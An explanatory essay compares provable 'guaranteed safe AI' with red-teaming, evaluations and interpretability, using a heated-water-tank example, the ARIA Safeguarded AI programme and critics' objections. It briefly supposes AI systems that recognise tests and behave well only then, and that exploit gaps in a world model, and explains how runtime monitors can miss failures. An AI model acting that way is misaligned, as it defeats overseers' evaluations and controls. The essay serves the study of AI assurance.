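# Judging provable AI safety against testing and other heuristic methods, not against perfection

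## Two ways of arguing that an AI system is safe

Before a company lets an AI system steer a car or run part of a power grid, someone has to give reasons to believe it will not do serious harm. Engineers call a structured argument for this, with its evidence, a safety case. For today's most capable AI systems, the evidence comes mostly from testers who question the system, attack it, study its internals and judge from what they find. Some computer scientists want to rely more on mathematical proof. A proof can cover cases that no tester thought of, but it always starts from assumptions, and some of those will be doubtful for an AI system operating in the real world. How much that matters depends on what the proof is compared with, and supporters and critics of the approach disagree about the right comparison.

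### A guarantee for a water tank

The best-known version of the proposal is the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). It gives the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches that derive a quantitative safety guarantee from three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

Suppose an AI controller heats the water in a tank. Once a minute it reads a thermometer and switches the heater on or off for the coming minute, and it tries to heat when electricity is cheap. The controller is a large neural network, and nobody understands how it reaches its decisions. The water must stay below 50 degrees.

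That last requirement is the safety specification, the formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The world model is the mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and it contains most of a guarantee's assumptions about reality. For the tank, there are four: the water starts below 50 degrees, the thermometer is never wrong by more than 1 degree, a minute of heating adds at most 2 degrees, and the water does not get warmer with the heater off. The verifier is the procedure that checks a system or its output against the specification, relative to the world model. Here it sits between the controller and the heater and blocks any command to heat when the thermometer shows 47 degrees or more.

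The proof has two cases. If the verifier lets the heater run, the thermometer shows less than 47, so the water is below 48, and after a minute of heating it is still below 50. If the heater is off, the water does not get warmer, so water that was below 50 stays below 50. Since the water starts below 50, it is below 50 after any number of minutes. The proof doesn't require anyone to understand the neural network, which Dalrymple and colleagues count as a strength of the approach.

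The tank's builder now has a guarantee, which is a proved statement that a system meets its specification, or fails with at most a given probability, provided stated assumptions hold. Here, the water stays below 50 if the four assumptions hold. But if someone moves the tank into the afternoon sun, the water may warm up even with the heater off. The proof is then still correct, but it no longer applies to this tank.

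Real equipment breaks, so many guarantees will give a probability rather than a certainty. Suppose the relay behind the heater sticks closed with a probability of at most one in a million in any given minute. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the chance of a stuck relay during a day is at most 0.144 per cent, and the water stays below 50 all day with a probability of at least 99.856 per cent. The 0.144 per cent is a bound, meaning that the probability of failure does not exceed it if the assumptions behind it hold.

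The formal definition in the position paper has the same structure. The specification ψ takes a policy π (the controller's way of choosing actions) and a world model m, and returns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1. For the tank, this is the probability that it stays below 50 degrees for a whole day. The verifier computes or estimates that number and may return a range, here 0.99856 to 1. The system qualifies if the verifier's answer lies in a permissible set, and Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide the acceptable risk through collective deliberation. If a regulator required at least 99.9 per cent a day, this range would extend too low to qualify, and the builder would need a better relay.

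Besides its stated assumptions, a proof takes for granted the proof checker, the compiler that translates the checker's code, the runtime software and the hardware, which together form the trusted base. Some of this base can be small. According to the position paper, a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof, however hard the proof was to find.

The assumptions about the tank are deliberately loose. Suppose a minute of heating really adds between 1.2 and 1.6 degrees, depending on how full the tank is. The world model allows anything up to 2. A model that allows for everything the real system can do, and possibly more, is a sound overapproximation, and whatever is provably safe in it is safe in reality. A more precise assumption could have been worse. An engineer who used the average, 1.4 degrees, could prove that heating is safe at a reading of 47.5. But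 if the tank were nearly empty and the thermometer read one degree low, the water would go from 48.5 to 50.1. Ammann (2025), a co-author of the position paper, makes the same point in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that a model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 can be accurate without being exact, and that accuracy matters more than exactness for soundness.

The same technique can account for people. Nobody can predict whether a caretaker will open the lid, so the model lists everything the caretaker might do, and the verifier has to check the specification against every item on the list. This caution makes the system less useful. Our verifier will often block heating when another minute would have done no harm, and if the model were loose enough to allow any temperature at all, it would be sound but the verifier would permit nothing. People disagree about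 whether anyone can build a model of a messy setting that is both sound and tight enough to be useful.

A runtime monitor adds some protection against a wrong model by checking the deployed system for signs that the assumptions have failed and triggering a fallback if it finds any. With the heater off and a thermometer accurate to within 1 degree, the reading should never rise by more than 2 degrees from one minute to the next. If it does, some assumption is false, and the monitor can cut the power and open a cold-water valve. Switching a system off is not always safe (a self-driving car in motion still needs a driver), so Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a trustworthy backup system suited to the setting. Monitors also miss some failures. A thermometer that always reads 5 degrees low violates the world model, but its readings change normally from minute to minute, so the monitor could detect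 the error only by comparing them with a second thermometer.

The tank example is easy because everyone agrees what "below 50 degrees" means and the physics fits in four lines. The position paper's examples include self-driving cars, data centres and machines that synthesise DNA, and its definition requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. "Does not cause harm to a human" is much harder to define than a temperature limit. Ammann claims a narrower scope for the approach than some critics assume. She thinks it suits fields with solid science behind them, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and does not expect it to yield safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain.

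### Red-teaming, evaluations and interpretability

Most confidence in AI systems today is heuristic assurance, meaning it comes from red-teaming, evaluations or interpretability rather than proof. These methods are applied directly to the system and need no formal model of its surroundings. They produce quite different kinds of evidence.

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for harmful behaviour by people or programs acting as adversaries. A red team testing the tank might pour in hot water, swap the sensor wires or give the controller an electricity price of zero. Red-teaming produces a list of failures, each specific enough for the developer to fix or to justify cancelling a release. An empty list is harder to interpret, because the tank may be safe or the red team may not have thought of the right attacks.

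An evaluation is a fixed or generated set of tests that yields a score. For example, the controller might run through a thousand simulated days and keep the water below 50 on 998 of them. For language models, evaluators look for a capability, such as skill at breaking into computers, or a propensity, such as a tendency to deceive. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) describes the default practice as "low-n sampling", which means taking a small number of draws from a vast space.

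Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain or predict its behaviour. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* summarises the work as breaking the network into components, interpreting them, and checking that the interpretation is right. In the tank's controller, researchers might find a group of artificial neurons that tracks the water temperature, then show that suppressing those neurons changes when the controller heats the water. The resulting explanation can support predictions about untested situations if it is correct and leaves out nothing important.

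Such results are also conditional, since a score of 998 out of 1,000 is informative about next winter only if the simulated days resemble next winter's. Testing and theory can support the same safety case. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for quantitative assurance from "either or both" kinds of argument, although they doubt that testing alone can provide enough of it for the most dangerous systems.

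### A scale from ad hoc tests to readable proofs

The position paper puts testing and proof on one scale, which ranks verifiers from 0 to 10 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Several of the middle levels involve fuzzing, a kind of automated testing in which a program generates inputs, observes the response and then generates new inputs that are more likely to cause trouble. The right-hand column applies each level to the tank.

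| Level | What the verifier does | For the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative assurance | The builder offers an opinion |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests | An engineer tries a few awkward situations |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, comparable across systems | Every controller on the market faces the same 200 scenarios |
| 3 | Fills test templates with random values | Starting temperature and water level vary at random |
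| 4 | Black-box fuzzing, guided by the system's responses | A program alters the scenarios that came closest to 50 degrees |
| 5 | White-box fuzzing, guided by internal states as well | The program also tries to flip values inside the neural network |
| 6 | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever | Every possible sequence of readings would turn up eventually |
| 7 | The same coverage in the limit, with white-box search for likely trouble | The most suspicious sequences come up early |
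| 8 | Level 7 with a formula for what remains uncovered after a finite time | After a week the engineers know how much they have not yet covered |
| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero relative to the world model | The 0.144 per cent a day |
| 10 | A level 9 bound with a proof that people can read and check | The two-case proof, which fits in a paragraph |

Dalrymple and colleagues require level 8, 9 or 10 for strong guarantees. This is a sensible threshold, because only from level 8 upwards can engineers who have searched for a week without finding a failure quantify how much they have missed. The paper's definition of guaranteed safe AI is slightly broader, since it also includes asymptotic guarantees, which become correct only in the limit of unlimited computation. Ammann places these at levels 6 and 7 and concedes that, although the estimate becomes more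 trustworthy as computation continues, it may be wrong at any given moment because the search has missed a whole region.

In 2024 the top levels were hard to reach. The position paper describes the burden as very high even for relatively simple properties of software, because the proofs took scarce expert labour, and expresses the hope that AI would take over much of this work. Automation has since improved quickly. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk of November 2025, Max Tegmark of MIT reported that automated tools could now prove that a given program meets its specification in 96 per cent of his group's test cases, up from 68 per cent a year earlier. When the AI had to write both the program and the proof, the success rate ranged from 27 to 82 per cent, depending on the programming language.

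Those figures concern only the verifier. The position paper has separate scales for world models and specifications. The world-model scale runs from assumptions buried in training data to models formally proven to respect the laws of physics, and then to specifications that hold in every possible world. A level 10 proof based on a careless world model is a flawless proof about a tank that differs from the real one, while even a crude level 1 test at least involves the real tank if the engineer runs it on the actual equipment.

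### How the exchange arose

The argument began with a stronger claim than the position paper's. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) called provable compliance with human requirements "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The position paper, published in May 2024, included a wider range of methods and weaker kinds of guarantee. That August, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024), posted on the web forum LessWrong, replied that formal verification works on fully specified systems of symbols, whereas physics, chemistry and biology have no complete symbolic rules. Hatfield-Dodds followed in October with a lightning talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He maintained a widely used software-testing library and said he liked formal verification, but he thought its advocates had only moved the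 difficulty, because they still had to show that the world model matched the world. Early in 2025 Ammann answered both men, speaking for herself and not for her co-authors on the position paper. She argued that the approach deserves serious investment and that some critics had mistaken it for a promise of complete safety. In the comments under her post, Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware", while Omohundro insisted that formal methods were underrated.

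Both sides want to keep testing and speak of a portfolio of methods, but they disagree about how to judge a safety guarantee. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI hold that a guarantee with doubtful assumptions need only give better grounds for confidence than red-teaming, evaluations and interpretability, which also rest on assumptions. Critics hold that a proof from false premises can do more damage than admitted uncertainty because it creates misplaced confidence, where people trust a system more than the evidence supports and drop other safeguards. Others ask instead whether the system meets a fixed safety standard, as an aircraft or a nuclear plant must, regardless of which method supplies the evidence.

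## The case for comparing guarantees with the available alternatives

The most common objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the world model will be wrong. Dickson argues that any proof will be about a simplified description of the world, while the harm would happen in the world itself. Defenders accept this but argue that it also counts against other methods.

Dalrymple and colleagues call the objection "fully general", meaning it would count equally against any other strategy for making AI safe. They argue that a world model only makes explicit the assumptions that every strategy needs. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann adds that "it is not immediately clear" that guarantees need more assumptions than other approaches, or more contentious ones. She makes an exception for a solution to "ambitious alignment", which would reliably give a powerful AI the goals people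 want it to have, but which nobody has found.

Put together, the defence has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Every method of showing that an AI system is safe relies on assumptions about the world, and these may be false.
2. A guarantee needs no more assumptions than red-teaming, evaluations or interpretability, and they are no more contentious.
3. The assumptions behind a guarantee are explicit, which makes it easier for people to audit, challenge and monitor them.
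4. If its assumptions hold, a guarantee covers every situation that the world model allows, including those no tester tried.
5. People choosing a safety method should compare it with the other methods they could use, and not with certainty.

Conclusion: even a guarantee with doubtful assumptions can give better grounds for confidence than the alternatives, so the approach is worth developing.

Ammann's conclusion is no stronger than this, and she doesn't claim that the approach will succeed. Omohundro goes much further in a comment under her post, arguing that a complex system without a formal proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe because powerful AI systems will find and exploit every weakness. That claim depends on a premise about future attackers that a comparison of methods cannot establish.

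### No promise of a zero failure rate

The defence works only if the people making it promise less than perfection, and Dickson doubted that they did. He wrote that most advocates expected proofs that "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%" for complex AI software in the physical world. Agustín Martínez Suñé, a computer scientist who has since joined the staff of a British research programme on guaranteed safe AI, pointed out in the comments that the proposal requires a bound on the probability of failure, like the water tank's 0.144 per cent a day, not a probability of zero.

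Dickson replied that Tegmark and Omohundro had promised more than this in 2023, and that only near-certainty would be enough for the gravest threats. Even a 1 per cent chance that a DNA synthesis machine produces a dangerous pathogen is too high when a single failure could be catastrophic and some people are trying to cause one. He also suspected that a proof offering 50 per cent confidence would need almost as detailed a model as one offering nearly 100 per cent, so aiming for less certainty would save little work. He invited counterexamples.

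An electrical grid may be an example. If the present controller causes a local blackout every few years, an operator would welcome a proof that its replacement has at most a 1 per cent chance of causing one each year. Dickson's argument is stronger where an attacker chooses the inputs. If one input in a hundred defeats the safeguard, an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

### How far shared fallibility goes

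Every method relies on assumptions, so the mere possibility that guarantees could be wrong is not enough reason to reject them. But one fallible method can still be much less reliable than another. Shared fallibility at most puts guarantees and tests on an equal footing, and defenders of guarantees need their other premises to show that guarantees are better.

Dalrymple and colleagues go further, writing that if nobody can build a world model accurate enough to ensure that an AI system meets a specification, then it is presumably impossible to ensure this by any other means. That is plausible if "ensure" means something close to "prove", but people can gain weaker kinds of confidence without a model. A clinical trial can show that a drug is safe for most patients even when nobody understands how the drug works. The researchers have to assume that future patients will resemble those in the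 trial, but they don't have to write down a model of human biology. Similarly, an engineer who tests the actual water tank doesn't have to assume how many degrees a minute of heating adds, because the test uses the real heater.

Whether a guarantee's assumptions are more contentious than a tester's therefore depends on the domain. The proof about the tank compares well with testing because it needs four loose assumptions that anyone with a few instruments can check. A guarantee for a chatbot would need a world model that covers what people do after reading the chatbot's answers, and Ammann herself considers safety in natural language too hard to specify.

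Defenders have a better argument, based on how AI differs from medicine. Evaluators must assume that their tests resemble later use, and Dalrymple and colleagues give two reasons why this may be false. First, the surroundings can change. Human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, and a good record from earlier test drives would then be a poor guide. Second, the system may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, which no drug can do. If a verifier checks every command before it takes effect, evaluators need not assume that the AI behaves the same way in tests and in use. For a capable and possibly deceptive system, a guarantee therefore replaces a contentious assumption about the AI with assumptions about equipment and surroundings, which is an improvement where the science is solid.

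The position paper also argues that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. It reasons that the AI systems that worry people most are those that could reliably carry out complicated plans, and such plans require good predictions, so if AI ever becomes that dangerous, good world models will be possible too. This doesn't quite follow, because a plan needs only one route to harm, while a guarantee has to cover every route. A neural network might also predict the world very well without containing any model that people could read and audit.

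### What explicit assumptions make possible

Proof forces people to state their premises, because a proof checker rejects any proof that depends on an unstated one. An evaluator, by contrast, can publish a score without listing the assumptions behind it. The checker does not test whether the premises are true, but an outside auditor at least knows which premises to examine.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* contrasts this with Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written set of principles. Anyone can read the principles, but it is unclear how they translate into the model's behaviour. Ammann also expects guarantees to help parties that do not trust one another. For example, two rivals might agree to limit the computing power used in training, and each could check a proof that the other had kept to the limit. If they relied on evaluations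 and red-teaming instead, they would probably have to share commercial or strategic secrets before either believed the other.

Dickson asked how an inspector would know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. Ammann proposes tying the proof to the device cryptographically and using hardware that nobody can secretly alter, which requires further assumptions. In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 thesis for the British programme she was by then directing, Ammann still listed this problem among the open challenges.

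Regulators could also benefit. Besides setting a limit on the risk, a regulator could tell the tank's builder that this heater adds 3 degrees a minute and demand a new proof. A report that capable testers found nothing is harder to dispute. But evaluators can also state their assumptions and put a number on the risk, so any quantitative safety case has this advantage, with or without a proof.

Hatfield-Dodds called runtime monitoring an excellent idea that would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a guarantee is unconditional. But a conditional guarantee, like the one for the water tank, holds only under stated assumptions, so engineers have a reason to monitor the system and know which assumptions to check.

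Explicit modelling also lets designers choose assumptions that are cautious enough to be safe. Dickson argued that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require a molecule-by-molecule simulation of the whole human body. Ammann proposes an easier question, which is whether any protein the virus codes for can help it enter a human cell. Scientists would model each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells, and if no pair allowed entry, the virus could not infect anyone. This check would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. Ammann admits that the defence system she would like to build around it is beyond present capabilities.

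Omohundro's proposal for the same problem avoids most of the biology. A biosafety board lists the permitted DNA sequences, and the synthesis machine produces only those. Engineers then have to prove only that no AI can make the machine depart from the list. The board may still approve a dangerous sequence, but it could make the same mistake if engineers tested the machine instead. A well-chosen specification can leave a guarantee with few contentious assumptions of its own, although this one also blocks every useful sequence that the board has not yet considered.

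All these benefits depend on people checking, and critics fear that a proof will make people check less.

### The record of bridges

Dalrymple and colleagues support their case with the history of bridge building. They write that about 25 per cent of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade (citing McCullough, 2001), and that a deeper theoretical understanding of civil engineering then reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade (citing Cook, 2014). Taken at face value, these figures mean the failure rate fell by a factor of more than 60.

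The older figure covers newly built bridges, while the modern one appears to cover bridges of every age, so the two do not measure quite the same thing. If "within the decade" means before 1880, a typical bridge in the older figure had stood for only about five years, and a full ten-year count would have been at least as bad.

Comparing the two failure rates doesn't show how much of the improvement came from theory, because since the 1870s builders have also replaced iron with steel, authorities have introduced regular inspections, and engineers have learned from each collapse. Structural theory also differs from a formal proof of safety. A bridge engineer calculates with a simplified model and adds a generous margin, and Dalrymple and colleagues use the example to argue for quantified safety in general.

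Even so, the comparison supports an important part of the defence, because engineers build reliable bridges with models that are wrong in detail, provided they err on the side of caution. The comparison is less informative about AI systems under attack, because attackers, unlike ordinary traffic on a bridge, deliberately look for weak points.

### Better at the same task

The claim that guarantees are better than testing is clear only if both methods have the same job. Suppose the operator of a power grid wants an AI system to balance supply and demand, and has two million pounds to spend on assurance. One team would spend the money on a world model and a verifier, and another would spend it on simulations and red-teaming. The operator wants to know which team would make the grid safer at the same level of service. The level of service has to be the same because a verifier could otherwise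 score better on safety by blocking nearly everything the AI tries to do.

The operator also has to count the same harms when judging the proof and the tests. A proof covers only what the specification mentions. If the specification is about blackouts, the proof doesn't rule out an AI that prevents them by buying power at ruinous prices. A tester might notice this without having looked for it.

In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates often change the task depending on what they are arguing. When they discuss feasibility, he wrote, they say the approach suits well-understood closed domains and excludes natural language, but when they argue for its importance, they say the world needs rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI. He added that they present the approach as a complement to current practice while also calling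 that practice irresponsible and inadequate. He conceded that these claims often come from different people. Hatfield-Dodds had attended the workshop where the position paper was drafted and had declined an offer to become a co-author.

Ammann gives a partial answer. The AI can be very general even if the task is closed, because the verifier checks only the output. A system too dangerous to talk to directly might still plan deliveries or schedule power stations if it can act only through commands that a verifier has approved. Each application would be narrow, but she hopes that a common way of producing them would make the approach broadly useful. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work this would cover. The fraction matters because companies will presumably keep using AI for the rest, where the guarantee doesn't help.

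She also argues that verified software would protect power grids, water supplies and other infrastructure against attacks by people or by AI. This is a good reason to invest in verification, but here the alternative is ordinary, regularly patched software. If verified software protected a water system better, that would be no evidence that a guarantee for an AI model beats red-teaming the model.

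The remaining reply is that the methods can be used together. Ammann wants an "anytime" portfolio that includes guarantees and offers the best feasible protection at every stage of AI development. This removes the need to choose a single method, but somebody still has to divide the budget. The grid operator, who already tests the system, needs to know whether the next hundred thousand pounds would buy more safety if spent on proof or on further testing. A commenter who works on guaranteed safe AI said that "guaranteed" is a misnomer if the approach adds a few imperfect layers of protection among many.

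### Whether there is a guarantee to compare

Hatfield-Dodds's bluntest charge was "vaporware", meaning software that its makers announce but never deliver. Another commenter called this unfair because the position paper was less than a year old, nobody had promised major projects for 2024, and funders were already paying for work that would serve as a test. The commenter agreed, though, that there was no compelling demonstration yet.

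Hatfield-Dodds had also offered a bet about a lock that provably nobody can pick. He made the offer in a comment on *Provably Safe AI*, a summary of discussions that Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro held in July 2024. Anyone betting against him had until the end of 2024 to put up at least 1,000 dollars, and the result was due by the end of 2026 unless the parties agreed otherwise.

The replies turned to what counts as picking a lock. One respondent suggested an open challenge at Defcon, a hacker conference, but first wanted to know whether it would count if a robot arm took the master key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket and put it in the lock. Another answered that finding a sound definition is a large part of what makes verification hard, and preferred to let a trusted third party decide. If a single lock raises such problems, a specification of harm for a general AI system will raise many more.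 Early in 2025 Hatfield-Dodds wrote that he would love to see a demonstration project and "perhaps lose my bet".

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the most direct test, a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, whose first director was Dalrymple. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) describes a plan to use frontier AI to help build a "gatekeeper", an AI that understands the consequences of another AI's actions and keeps it within agreed limits. The programme was to end with a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain. Nine teams then received funding to develop quantitative safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

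In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop specialised machine learning. Dalrymple gave his reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and he thought that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the cancelled work to a toolkit for mathematical modelling and proof. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall.

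ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also records that the agency dropped a planned funding call for AI systems that control physical processes and turned to cybersecurity. Existing projects would run to completion. One had involved interviewing more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and building mathematical models of how those chains work. ARIA said it made the change because AI had advanced faster than it had projected, and because its hope of keeping high-risk AI from becoming openly available had proved false. Ammann added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

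Neither explanation is an admission that good world models are impossible. Still, the programme has moved from a domain where critics doubted formal verification to one where they had always granted that it works. A commenter under Ammann's 2025 post had already objected that better software security, though welcome, is not really an AI safety agenda. Another replied that security matters a great deal for AI safety if a hostile state can steal a powerful model.

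By late 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. The projects' targets ranged from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. In a further call for proposals on its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA asked for proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions" and provided for a red team to attack every verified system, so the call combined proof with adversarial testing. The toolkit was still under construction, and the programme is due to end in December 2027.

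Verified software already exists, so calling it "vaporware" is too harsh. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system core that withstood sustained red-teaming on real machines, including a manned helicopter. But ARIA still describes its demonstrations for AI systems that act in the physical world as future work. A company deciding whether to release a general-purpose AI model therefore has test results but no comparable guarantee.

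## The case that a stated but false assumption is worse than admitted uncertainty

A company in that position at least knows what it lacks. A guarantee with a false premise might leave the company worse off, because it would trust its system for a reason that did not hold. This worry predates today's AI and goes back to a dispute over ordinary computer programs.

### Fetzer's objection to verified programs

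In the 1980s some computer scientists hoped to prove programs correct the way mathematicians prove theorems. The philosopher James Fetzer argued against this in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He held that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure. But a running program causes physical events, he argued, and people can learn what a physical system does only from experience. He concluded that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

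In *Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter to the journal, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven other verification researchers (1989) objected that their field had never promised absolute guarantees about hardware, so Fetzer was attacking a straw man. They also took him to mean that verification is useless and possibly harmful because it cannot give certainty. Fetzer denied this in a reply printed below the letter, saying that nobody should pursue verification "in the false belief" that it can guarantee how a program will perform. This was an early form of the worry about misplaced confidence, and Fetzer was objecting to the false belief rather than to proof itself.

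Fetzer's distinction is sound, but it applies to all applied mathematics. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, points out that E = mc² is also a theorem and relates to dramatic physical effects. The logician Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, thought that the models used in program verification were better than most, so a genuine proof about the model was usually a reliable sign of what the machine would do. He was much less confident about models of the computer's surroundings and users. Many bugs, he wrote, come from situations the designers failed to anticipate rather than from programming errors, and modelling a computer or even the solar system is "a piece of cake" next to modelling what a user believes and wants. Fetzer's objection is therefore weak against a verified program but much stronger against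 a world model that includes people.

Fetzer wrote that some cruise missiles can reprogram themselves on the way to the target, so anyone who wanted to verify those programs would have to do it in flight. Guaranteed safe AI is similar because the verifier has to check an AI system's outputs as they appear.

### Dickson's Mars lander

Dickson applied the same distinction to AI, using the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, as his main example. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used a verification tool called PropCheck. According to Dickson, this guaranteed that the onboard software had no internal bugs, but not that the rover would land safely or that its computer had no defective transistors. He added that about half of all Mars missions had failed and that software accounted for about 20 per cent of the failure risk, so even perfect software would leave 80 per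 cent of it.

His figures are roughly right. The study he cites, *A Study on Mars Probe Failures* (Biswal and Annavarapu, 2021), counts 33 successful and 33 failed probes. *Mars Missions Failure Report Assortment* (Biswal and Annavarapu, 2019) counts whole missions instead and reports setbacks in 26 of 44 attempts, or 59 per cent. The 2021 study's table lists 35 losses, six of them (17 per cent) under software or programming. That share rises to 23 per cent if we leave out the nine probes lost before their own missions began.

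Verified code would not have prevented all six cases. The programming category includes wrong commands sent to a probe, and according to the table, the trouble in two of the cases began with an antenna or a gyroscope.

Dickson also overstated the guarantee. *Formal Verification Ensures The Perseverance Rover Lands Safely On Mars*, by Hupcey and Campbell, gives the account of Siemens, whose tool, PropCheck, was used. Engineers applied it to the design of a chip in the navigation system that compared live camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. The check covered the chip's behaviour for all "legal" inputs, but not the lander's software in general.

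The lander example shows that a correct guarantee can leave out most of what can go wrong, but not that the guarantee did any harm. The engineers used PropCheck to complement their simulations, and removing even a small part of the risk was useful. The example would support admitting uncertainty only if Dickson had evidence that the proof led somebody to take other risks less seriously.

### Open worlds and a relocated problem

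Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, put the objection more generally in a comment on the LessWrong post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*. He wrote that safety in an open world cannot be proved because the proof would require "perfect epistemic uncertainty quantification", meaning an exact measure of everything the designers don't know. A self-driving car, for example, has to deal with toddlers, deer, kangaroos and the new kinds of vehicle that come on the market every year.

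The post itself originally argued that if every car on the road follows certain rules, those cars will cause accidents only when their sensors are wrong. The author later added the conditions that no pedestrian jumps out where there is no crossing and that no meteor or lightning bolt hits the car, and allowed for a low probability of failure even then. A reader of the original version might have thought its explicit list of assumptions was complete.

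A sound overapproximation answers part of Dietterich's objection. The model doesn't have to predict where a kangaroo will jump if it covers everywhere the kangaroo could reach. But the modelers still have to think to include kangaroos, and if they instead assume that any object can appear anywhere at any speed, the car could never be allowed to drive. In his comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that anyone can build models that are sound and still permit useful action.

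In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds also distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and sees a substantial gap between each and the next. A proof can connect an implementation to its specification, but the problem of matching the model to the world remains, and he said the advocates had "just moved it around a bit". He would rather they spent the time on direct threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't.

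A commenter on Ammann's post who works on guaranteed safe AI in effect replied that if each component and each connection between components has its own guarantee, any remaining error must be in the world model or the specification. Moving a problem is useful if people can examine it in its new place. For example, an engineer who knows that the only doubtful premise concerns the tank's thermometer can buy a second thermometer. But Hatfield-Dodds is right that somebody still has to examine the problem, and for an open world that may be most of the work.

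These objections are mostly that the approach is futile. To show that a false premise also makes people less safe than admitting their ignorance would, a critic must explain how the premise causes additional harm. It could do so in at least four ways: the bound may stop holding without warning, people may drop other safeguards, a capable AI may exploit whatever the model leaves out, and people may repeat the word "guaranteed" without its conditions.

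### A bound that lapses without warning

When a premise fails, the proof no longer supports any bound, and nobody gets a warning. Suppose the tank's thermometer starts to read 5 degrees too low. The verifier will now permit heating at any actual temperature below 52 degrees, while the builder still quotes a risk of 0.144 per cent a day. An engineer who had only said "we haven't seen it overheat" would be just as unaware of the fault but wouldn't be quoting a precise number. This mechanism is a reconstruction. Dickson says that guarantees concern simplified representations of the world, which implies that they can lapse unnoticed, but he doesn't develop the point.

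A false premise is not always disastrous. Barwise observes that if the world is continuous enough, axioms that are nearly true lead to conclusions that are nearly true. If a minute of heating adds 2.1 degrees instead of 2, our tank can reach at most 50.1. Software is less continuous, so a small error can have a large effect. Paulson compares it to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it. He was warning about testing, which this discontinuity also makes less reliable.

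Defenders reply that the model can include uncertainty about its own assumptions. Ammann distinguishes uncertainty about what will happen, which a probability can express, from uncertainty about which probabilities are right. If the tank's builder doesn't know how often the relay sticks, the model can allow any rate from one in ten million to one in a million a minute, and the proof must hold for every rate in that range. She argues that, for the same reason, the model doesn't need complete data about the starting state, which Dickson had thought unobtainable for most AI threats. This is a good answer to doubts that somebody has thought of, but it doesn't answer Dietterich's objection, which is about cases like a builder who never considered the relay.

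Another reply is to have each guarantee cover a shorter period. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or goes into a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Errors then have less time to accumulate. If the model underestimates heating by 0.1 degrees a minute, its prediction is off by 0.1 degrees after one minute and by 1 degree after ten minutes of heating without a new reading.

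Ammann describes black-box simplex, which needs to look only about two steps ahead. An advanced controller runs the system while a simpler, more cautious one stands by. Before each step, the verifier checks whether the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety if the advanced one continued for two more steps. If not, the cautious controller takes over while it still can. Dickson had listed "short periods of time" among the limits of what anyone could guarantee, but this design uses a short period deliberately. However, some harms appear long after the actions that cause them. A two-step check on a DNA synthesis machine is useful only if the specification forbids making the pathogen, because the illness comes weeks later.

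### Whether monitoring makes sense if there is a guarantee

A runtime monitor is supposed to provide the missing warning. Someone who believes a conditional guarantee can still have reason to monitor, contrary to Hatfield-Dodds's view that believing the guarantee makes monitoring pointless. The tank's builder, for example, can trust the proof and still doubt that its four assumptions will hold tomorrow.

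The retort is stronger as a point about where the safety comes from. Once an assumption fails, the proof contributes nothing, and the outcome depends on whether the monitor detects the failure in time and the fallback works. Suppose the sun warms the tank by half a degree a minute with the heater off. The monitor can confirm a fault only when the reading has risen by more than 2 degrees, the most that thermometer error can explain. With a steady thermometer error and one reading a minute, that takes five minutes. If the water began just below 50 degrees, it is almost at 52.5 by the time the monitor detects the false assumption, which is too late.

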